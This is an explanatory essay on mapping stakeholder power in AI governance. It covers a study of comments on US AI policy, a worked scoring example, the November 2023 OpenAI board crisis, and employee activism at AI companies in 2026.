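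Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for type of submitter and about 85% of the time for worldview. The team chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, and added rules for ambiguous cases. They later corrected a few errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal opinion filed under Microsoft. Agreement between models is only limited evidence of accuracy, since both can mislabel a comment in the same way. A sample of comments labelled by people would have been a better check.

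The companies broadly agreed that the United States should lead in AI, that it needed more infrastructure, and that federal law should override a patchwork of state laws. They disagreed on most other questions. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed, while Microsoft and IBM emphasized public trust more, though they preferred voluntary standards to binding ones. Anthropic was unusual in asking for mandatory tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks. Meta opposed Anthropic's call for export restrictions on certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Civil rights and digital rights groups called for audits, public oversight and redress for people harmed by AI systems, and tended to welcome state laws.

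Anthropic and Meta would be allies on a map about power stations and opponents on one about open models, which is good evidence for mapping decisions one at a time. Parties can also share a position for different reasons. Large companies and venture capital firms both wanted federal law to override state law, but the large companies wanted to operate nationally under one set of rules, while the venture capital firms wanted to spare start-ups the cost of complying with fifty. A state law that exempted small companies might satisfy the venture capital firms without helping Google.

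The labels warrant more caution than the close reading. The "civil society" label covers 97% of the classified comments, including those from private individuals, universities, JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. The contrast between industry and civil society therefore rests mostly on the few dozen submissions that Carvão and colleagues read themselves.

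One of the coding rules is also doubtful. The model had to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if the comment stressed American leadership in the context of international competition. But the request for comments followed an executive order about removing barriers to American leadership, so anyone hoping to persuade the White House had a reason to stress it. Some commenters labeled as hawks may have done so only for that reason.

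Carvão and colleagues removed comments that contained nothing a policymaker could act on, including one that said AI "has no place in the future of America". That is reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but a stakeholder map should keep comments like this one, because outright opposition is a position, and people who hold it may vote or protest.

The commenters were self-selected, so Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion. The number of comments also doesn't measure leverage. Civil society sent more than 500 times as many as Big Tech, but that doesn't mean it had 500 times the influence.

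### A worked example

Suppose a privately held developer has finished a model, and its testers ask for three more months. The company has promised its staff a tender offer in six weeks, and a delay might scare off the buyers. Someone at the company scores three parties from 1 to 5 on each attribute.

The employees get 4 for power, because many of them could leave for a competitor. They get 3 for legitimacy, since they earned their shares but nobody owes them a particular price, and 5 for urgency, because the sale is close. The cloud partner gets 5 for power, because the developer can't run its models without it, 3 for legitimacy, and only 2 for urgency, since the developer pays it whatever happens. The public gets 1 for power and 5 for legitimacy, because it would be harmed by accidents without having agreed to the risk. It gets 4 for urgency, because the company may be unable to undo the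 harm after a release.

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Sum | Product | Sum with legitimacy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 60 | 15 |
| Cloud partner | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| Public | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Adding the scores puts the employees first and leaves the cloud partner and the public tied. Multiplying them puts the public clearly last. Doubling the weight of legitimacy before adding moves the public into a tie for first. The underlying scores are the same in all three cases, so the changes in the public's rank come entirely from the scoring rule.

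Adding the scores makes sense only if a strong moral claim can make up for a lack of power. Multiplying them makes sense only if it mostly can't, because one very low score drags down the whole product. If the public's power rose from 1 to 2, its product would double to 40 and overtake the cloud partner's. Multiplying may be closer to how managers behave, while giving legitimacy extra weight may be closer to how they should behave, and it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

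The 1997 model's simple count has the same problem, because someone has to decide what score counts as having an attribute. If a 3 is enough, the employees are definitive, the cloud partner is dominant and the public is dependent. If a 4 is required, the cloud partner becomes dormant and drops below the public, while the employees no longer count as legitimate and join the hackers in the "dangerous" class.

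It is sensible to choose the rule before scoring anyone, then try a few others and see which results survive. Here, the employees rank above the cloud partner under every rule so far. With weighted addition, that would change only if power counted more than three times as much as urgency, because the two parties have the same score for legitimacy. The public's rank is much less secure, and anyone who reports it should say which rule produced it. (For formal votes there are more exact measures, called power indices, but most of the pressure on a company doesn't come through votes.)

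The example also shows why maps go out of date. Once the tender offer closes, the employees' urgency might fall from 5 to 2, giving them a sum of 9 and a product of 24. They would then rank below the cloud partner on both measures, and last of the three on the sum. A company that drew its map in week five and acted on it in week seven would prioritize a problem that no longer existed.

### Maps drawn for managers

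Critics object that stakeholder maps help managers get their way and push weak parties aside. The vocabulary partly supports this objection. Powerful parties are labeled "keep satisfied", and Bryson mentions finding out who should be "co-opted". Parties with little power are at most kept informed, however much they stand to lose.

The supply-chain analysis by Hopkins and colleagues covers power and urgency but leaves out legitimacy, on the ground that AI supply chains are too new for anyone to have settled whose claims are proper. That choice is understandable but not neutral. Without legitimacy, the sums in the worked example would be 9 for the employees, 7 for the cloud partner and 5 for the public.

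Hopkins and colleagues also describe how a lack of power keeps people from getting redress. They imagine a hospital that uses one AI model to transcribe doctors' speech and another to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update to the first model makes it worse at transcribing some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors reach the second model through patients' records, and doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients.

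This will be put right only if a remedy is possible and the necessary parties agree to it or someone forces them to. If a single company supplies all the software, it can trace and fix the fault fairly easily. But it has little reason to hurry unless the harm is widespread or a regulator takes an interest, and the hospital may be unable to reject one component without abandoning the whole package. In a competitive market, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same transcripts. Patients have the most to lose, but they don't choose the software in either market.

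The case is hypothetical, and Hopkins and colleagues did no interviews or fieldwork, so it shows how power could block redress but not how often it does. They concede that stakeholder analysis tends to neglect marginal parties, resistance and conflict, and often assumes that consensus is ideal.

The critics are right about how managers will tend to use these maps, but weak parties wouldn't necessarily be better off without them. A map that gives the public 5 for legitimacy and 1 for power makes the mismatch easy to see, if it shows the separate scores and not just a total. Bryson favours including people who have little power, and points out that a grid can help advance their interests. Campaigners can also draw one to look for an institution that has the power they lack.

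It would also help to let parties check their own entries, either directly or through a proxy who speaks for people who can't easily speak for themselves. In the hospital example, a doctor with one of the affected accents could have told the mapmaker something the software company didn't know.

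## Legal authority and practical leverage: OpenAI in November 2023

A stakeholder map usually gives each party a single score for power, which combines formal authority and leverage. Formal authority is the right to make a decision under law, a charter or a contract. Leverage is the ability to change a decision by giving, withholding or threatening something, and a party can have it without any formal authority. A board can dismiss a chief executive without anyone else's agreement, but it can't force the company's engineers to keep working. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it was clearly entitled to do. Five days later, Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

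### Exit, voice and withheld resources

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). An objection carries more weight if the people making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, they may not bother to object, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to try to change things from inside.

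In *Stakeholder Influence Strategies* (1999), the management scholar Jeff Frooman describes four ways to influence a company through the resources it needs. A party can withhold a resource or attach conditions to its continued supply, and it can do either directly or through an ally.

| | Directly | Through an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the resource | Researchers refuse to work on a model | Campaigners persuade business customers to cancel |
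| Attach conditions to its use | An investor pays in only if the developer publishes its safety tests | Residents persuade a town to limit the water it sells to a data centre |

Frooman predicts that the choice depends on who needs whom. If the company needs a party that can do without the company, that party can withhold what it supplies. If each needs the other, withholding would hurt both, so the party attaches conditions instead. A party that the company doesn't need has to work through an ally.

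A threat to withhold can be enough, provided the company believes that the party would accept the cost of carrying it out.

### What the board could legally do

In 2023, a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. Its for-profit subsidiaries raised money from investors, and employees held equity in them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Investors had accepted these terms. OpenAI advised them on its website to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and one subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit.

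The board had six members. Three had co-founded OpenAI: Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who together ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. According to OpenAI's (2023) dismissal announcement, the independent directors held no equity in the company, so nobody could influence them through the share price, but they also had less reason than the staff to consider it.

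Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft could block mergers, a dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. These powers did not cover replacing the chief executive, so the votes of four of the six directors were enough to do it.

### How the case against Altman came together

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. A jury rejected it in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The exhibits include text messages from the time, which are more reliable than memories two years later. But Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case, and most of the witnesses had reputations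 or money at stake.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors left and the majority was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said in an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that the independent directors then asked for supporting screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

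Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed Murati's accounts and didn't check them with the colleagues they concerned. When asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

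Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported at the time that Altman's dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Toner's testimony focused on honesty. She described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single decisive act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The two accounts overlap, since one of the complaints was that Altman had misled the board about safety processes. The directors also learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

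Second, Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, though in 2023 she looked like a bystander whom the board had pushed into the top job. In 2026 she testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

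On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

On Friday, Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. The directors told Altman at noon in San Francisco that he was being removed. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, Altman recalled telling them that this was "a terrible way to execute it" and being told that it was too late to stop. The public announcement, released immediately, said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

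Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of others. At a staff meeting that afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Many more told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Microsoft's first public response was a mild statement, quoted by O'Brien (2023), that it "remains committed to Mira and their team".

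On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion.

That weekend, the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner disputes this, and wrote in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute that she hadn't made the call happen and that the others hadn't supported a merger either. At the trial, she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.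 The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

By Sunday, Murati, the interim chief executive, was working against the board that had appointed her. She had rehired Altman and told him that D'Angelo knew. The board publicly reaffirmed its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked which way things were heading, Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

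On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 750 signed within days. Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI’s profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman* puts the share of staff who threatened to leave at 95%, which implies about 790 employees. Press reports at the time usually gave a total nearer 770, so the share may have been slightly higher. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed four days after voting for the dismissal. The board had therefore lost the support of Sutskever, who wrote its case against Altman, and Murati, his main source.

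Shear was not a firm ally of the board either. He threatened to resign unless it produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account written at the time.

On Tuesday, the talks turned to who would sit on a new board. Altman asked Nadella and Scott about candidates, and they gave their opinions freely. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Altman eventually proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman would return as chief executive but not, for the time being, as a director, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. OpenAI announced the deal that night.

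GeekWire describes Microsoft's part in this as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board had the formal authority to ignore it, but by Tuesday the directors were in a poor position to do so. Microsoft still didn't get everything it wanted. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky".

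### The map before and after

The table covers one decision, whether Altman should remain chief executive. The formal authority column comes from the documents. The leverage ratings are judgments, and the rating for share buyers is little more than a guess.

| Party | Formal authority over the decision | Leverage on November 16 | Leverage on November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Full | High, if the staff accepted their choice | Low, since one had changed sides and almost no staff backed them |
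| Mira Murati | None beyond her two days as interim chief executive | High, as the board's main source and chosen successor | High, but now on Altman's side |
| Employees | None | Moderate, since they could leave one by one | Very high, since they could leave together |
| Microsoft | None | Moderate, since cutting off OpenAI would hurt Microsoft | Very high, since it could take the whole staff |
| Sam Altman | One vote in six, until the dismissal | Moderate | High, since the staff would follow him |
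| Buyers of employees' shares | None | Low | Some, since they could call off the purchase |
| The public | None, except through a state attorney general | Very low | Very low |

Formal authority barely changed over those days, and almost all the change was in practical leverage. On Monday, the board could still appoint whomever it liked as chief executive, and had just done so. A stakeholder map drawn on Thursday from the charter and the contracts would have ranked the directors far above everyone else, and would have been useless by the weekend.

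The salience model, which ranks claims by power, legitimacy and urgency, explains part of the change. Employees and Microsoft had power and a legitimate interest all along, and the dismissal made their claims urgent. But the two also found a way to combine their power, which the model does not cover.

### Whose threat was credible

Microsoft's most obvious leverage was the computing power it supplied to OpenAI. A threat to cut it off would not have been very convincing, because Microsoft's own products depended on OpenAI's models. GeekWire's account of the messages mentions no such threat. Frooman's theory would predict that two companies so dependent on each other would bargain over conditions. Instead, Microsoft used withholding through an ally, by making it easier for OpenAI's employees to withhold their work.

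At $25 billion, the offer would have cost Microsoft almost twice the $13 billion it had put into OpenAI. It was still credible because Nadella thought the alternative was worse. In a deposition, he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to go to the competition. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he was worried about Google, Musk's company xAI and a new start-up run by Altman.

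Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Before it, hundreds of people would have had to resign without knowing where they would work or whether they would have enough chips. Altman and Brockman had considered founding a company, but SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* estimated that this would have delayed them by more than a year. At a Microsoft subsidiary, the employees would have money and computing power, and would work for Altman again. In Frooman's terms, the staff now depended much less on OpenAI, which still needed them as much as ever. California also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so the board couldn't use contracts to keep them from joining Microsoft.

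The 95% figure surely overstates how many employees would have left, because signing a letter is easy, and not signing takes some courage once several hundred colleagues have done so. That didn't help the board much, since losing even the few dozen people who knew how to train the largest models would have crippled the company.

It is less clear why the directors gave in, since they seem to have been prepared to lose the staff. On the Sunday night, Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi". (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that allowing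 the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

Many people thought that remark was reckless, but it can also be read as the board's only strong counter-threat. A charity whose purpose is safe AI might reasonably prefer no OpenAI to one it couldn't supervise. If the staff believed the directors would let the company fail, they had less to gain by threatening its collapse.

Microsoft's offer ruined this strategy. If the staff had moved there, the directors would have destroyed OpenAI, and its work would have continued under Altman with no charity overseeing him, which was the outcome they most wanted to prevent. Toner testified that Microsoft's readiness to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" on how best to serve the charity's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

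### Money, loyalty, an easy exit or silence

There are four common explanations for the board's defeat, and each has some evidence behind it.

The first is money. OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer at a valuation above $80 billion, according to SemiAnalysis, and a company without leaders would not attract buyers at that price. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate suggests how much employees had at stake. Divided among 790 people, it comes to about $32 million each, though the actual amounts must have varied enormously. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as a case of "superstakeholders" (staff and suppliers with large claims on future profits) pushing a company away from its mission.

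The financial motive was clear, but it is hard to show that it was decisive. Someone who cared only about the sale should have wanted the crisis to end quickly, under any chief executive the buyers would accept. By Monday, Altman's return was the safest way to achieve that, but on Friday afternoon, rallying behind Murati might have worked as well. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity, but people seldom admit to such worries, so his testimony is weak evidence.

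The evidence for loyalty is mostly about timing. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had reached out to Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Brockman and Pachocki resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had made any offers, so they took a greater risk than the people who signed the letter on Monday, who could go to Microsoft. Still, loyalty can't explain every signature. Murati's name was at the top of the letter, even though she had complained to Altman in writing about his management as early as September 2022 and had helped build the case against him. Her texts suggest that she was trying to keep the company together. She asked Nadella for a public show of support so that they wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

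Comparing employees who had a lot of unvested equity with recent hires who had little might help separate money from loyalty as motives for signing the letter. If both groups signed at the same rate and equally early, money probably mattered less than people assume. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The third explanation is that Microsoft made it easy for employees to leave. This can't account for the anger on Friday, which came before Microsoft acted, but it explains how scattered threats to resign became a single threat from nearly the whole company, and why the board yielded to it. It is the best supported of the four explanations because it is the only one that a director who voted for the dismissal has confirmed under oath.

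The last explanation is that the board didn't explain its decision. Employees heard that Altman hadn't been candid, but not about what. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and called the affair "amateur city". The new chief executive they had chosen couldn't get evidence from them either. In their letter, the staff attacked "the process" of the dismissal, which was easy to attack because nobody outside the board knew the grounds. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give their side.

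The board's silence certainly made things worse, but Murati's and Sutskever's actions are strong evidence that it wasn't decisive. They had assembled the evidence against Altman and knew the case better than anyone. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Both signed the letter anyway. Sutskever explained that, at that point, he was sure destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission. Since knowing the full evidence didn't keep these two from signing, a better press release is very unlikely to have stopped 750 others.

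### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way", which was a bad mistake about the party that mattered most. An influence diagram of the kind strategists recommend might have revealed it. The diagram would have had arrows from Altman to the staff and from the staff to Microsoft, but very few from the independent directors to anyone. Sutskever had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley that year.

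Murati's support was the most valuable thing the board could have secured in advance. Toner complained that Murati was watching to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was right about Murati's leverage, but the directors had also realised it too late. They gave her less than a day's notice and relied on her to defend a decision whose origins she didn't want to discuss. If they had asked her a week earlier whether she would tell the staff what she had told Sutskever, they would have learned whether they had a credible successor.

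The board could also have checked the evidence. The memo named several potential witnesses, and interviewing a few of them would have replaced hearsay with first-hand accounts to show Shear and Nadella. The risk was that Altman would hear of the interviews. He had many allies, and with a few days' warning he might well have stopped the vote. The secrecy therefore wasn't foolish, but it doesn't justify having so little ready to say afterward.

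Waiting until the tender offer had closed would also have helped the board. Employees would have had cash from selling shares and less to fear from a few months of confusion. They would still have held plenty of unsold equity, so the delay would have weakened their financial motive without removing it.

Microsoft's response is the hardest part of the counterfactual to predict. Its statement on Friday suggests that it could have accepted Murati as interim CEO, and Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". If the board had called him the day before and given specific reasons, he might have stayed neutral for longer, but he might also have used the extra day to prepare the subsidiary. By Saturday morning, researchers were already resigning and he was making other plans.

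With Murati's support, verified evidence and a completed share sale, the board would have had a reasonable, perhaps even good, chance of keeping Altman out. Without Murati, it would probably have lost however well it prepared everything else. Even with all three, some of the strongest researchers would have followed Altman, and the directors could not have stopped a large company from hiring them. If Microsoft had not hired them, Google and xAI would have been glad to.

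## Employees: pay in shares, scarce skills and dissent

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Fortune (2023) credited the threat with ending the crisis. They had this leverage because few people know how to train a frontier model and other companies were eager to hire them. Staff at the other frontier developers have leverage for the same reasons. It is harder to predict how they will use it, because their shares give them an interest in a higher valuation, but many also have strong views on how safe the models should be and who should have them.

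Employees have individual bargaining power only when they are hard to replace and could get a good job elsewhere. A recruiter at OpenAI could probably find a job at Google, but OpenAI could just as easily find another recruiter. An engineer who alone understands a system that no other company uses is hard to replace but has nowhere better to go. The researchers who plan the largest training runs meet both conditions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that bidding for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

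### How shares could pull a company toward profit

Hart and Zingales use "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains their model, in which a bidder offers to buy a "clean" public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Suppose a shareholder with 100 shares would give up $5,000 to keep the company clean, and accepting the bid would bring in an extra $1,000. The shareholder would refuse if that choice decided the outcome. But 100 shares out of a billion almost certainly won't decide it, so the shareholder doesn't feel responsible and takes the money. If most shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result.

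Directors who want to keep their seats may therefore make the company dirty before any bidder appears. They may do the same even if they expect no bid, because of the common belief that they must maximise the share price.

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pressure from shareholders tends to make companies drop commitments that reduce profit.
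2. OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this by giving ordinary shareholders little say over the board.
3. Both companies paid employees and suppliers partly in shares, because a start-up has little else to offer.
4. These employees and suppliers can cripple the company by withholding their labour or computing power.
5. People with large claims on future profits want more profitable decisions, even if they are riskier.
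6. The companies' unusual structures do little to restrain employees and suppliers.
7. So these "superstakeholders" will push the company toward profit.

In most companies, employees have a reason to fear the pursuit of profit, since lower wages and layoffs raise it. The chapter says that AI developers' staff don't have this fear, because they could quickly find other well-paid work. It also points out how fast their shares have grown. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.)

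The fourth premise is true of some employees and false of many others, but the fifth is the most doubtful. In Hart and Zingales's theory, shareholders ignore their consciences because each has so little influence on the outcome. A researcher who personally trains an AI model, and whose departure might delay it, has far more influence. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less drift from key staff than from small shareholders.

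On the other hand, employees' shares are worth far more than $1,000, and people easily convince themselves that whatever makes them rich also helps the world. Several cases from 2026 show what employees do when safety would require them to give something up.

### A statement the bosses signed

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories by the later count. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down in case the technology advanced faster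 than its makers could handle. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Employees risked very little by signing, because they were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 97% of the signatories had signed by launch day, which suggests a well-organised campaign more than a spontaneous revolt.

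Signing the statement also put little of the employees' wealth at risk. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Anthropic alone delayed a model by three months, some of its customers would move to OpenAI, and Anthropic's shares would probably fall. If every developer delayed by three months, each would lose some revenue but keep roughly the same market position. An employee who cared mostly about money could therefore sign the statement and still oppose any delay by their own company, so the signatures are weak evidence against the superstakeholder argument.

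The statement doesn't seem to have changed any specific decision so far. In September, Brockman and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep AI tools from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Neither promise creates a way to slow the whole field.

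John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped, more modestly, that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. The statement probably achieved this. An executive who wants to propose a joint slowdown no longer has to guess whether senior people at rival companies would take the idea seriously.

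### Pressure inside OpenAI

Staff disagreed more clearly with their leaders over Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the group's campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation or a moratorium on data centres. The group announced that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million in two equal parts.

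The couple gave the first $25 million in 2025. In February 2026, Leading the Future said the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told employees on the company's internal Slack in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Brockman had described the gift as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Others gave their own money to the opposing side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and to groups backing him. At Anthropic, employees and executives gave to the same side, so employees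 who donated weren't opposing their bosses.

On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman sent his message to staff ten days after publication.

The objectors risked annoying one of the most powerful people at the company, and some of them donated their own money. The best evidence that they changed Brockman's mind is a message in which he said he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". But he was writing to the people he had upset, who would have liked to hear that their objections mattered.

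The timing also gives some reason to doubt that staff pressure alone decided it. The money was overdue by April, well before the blog post, and in a May interview Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He also faced a public backlash. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. In July, a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 to the Alliance, but Brockman had already told them he had no plans to give again.

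The employees probably made a difference, and this is the best example from 2026 of staff changing a leader's decision, but the decision was about a private gift, not OpenAI's products. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees' July pledge was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given.

OpenAI's positions on state laws also moved toward what the objectors wanted. Curi reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring this about. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company debates a lot internally, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy.

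People close to the companies gave Curi a different explanation. Political opposition to AI was growing, safety incidents were drawing more scrutiny, and executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable. If regulation is coming anyway, it makes sense for companies to stop fighting it and try to shape it.

The late endorsement in California fits this explanation well, because a company risks little by supporting a bill that is likely to pass anyway. But the endorsement would also have come late if employees had needed months to persuade reluctant executives. The employees may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Their claim would be much more convincing if OpenAI had endorsed a bill that its staff wanted, that its lobbyists disliked and that looked likely to fail.

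Some officials in Washington think the researchers have too much influence. One person close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The "neutered" remark is some evidence that staff pressure matters, but it comes from someone with a reason to complain about that pressure.

### Leaving before the shares vest

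Jacob Coxon gave up more than those who signed statements, because he left the industry altogether. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and announced it in seven posts on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

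Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. In his view, researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

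Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Anthropic was already preparing for its stock market listing. The size of the grant isn't public, but the timing makes it hard to argue that he was acting for money. But a single resignation can't refute a claim about what employees generally do, and those who stayed until their shares vested may have fully agreed with him.

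Some of them said they did, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

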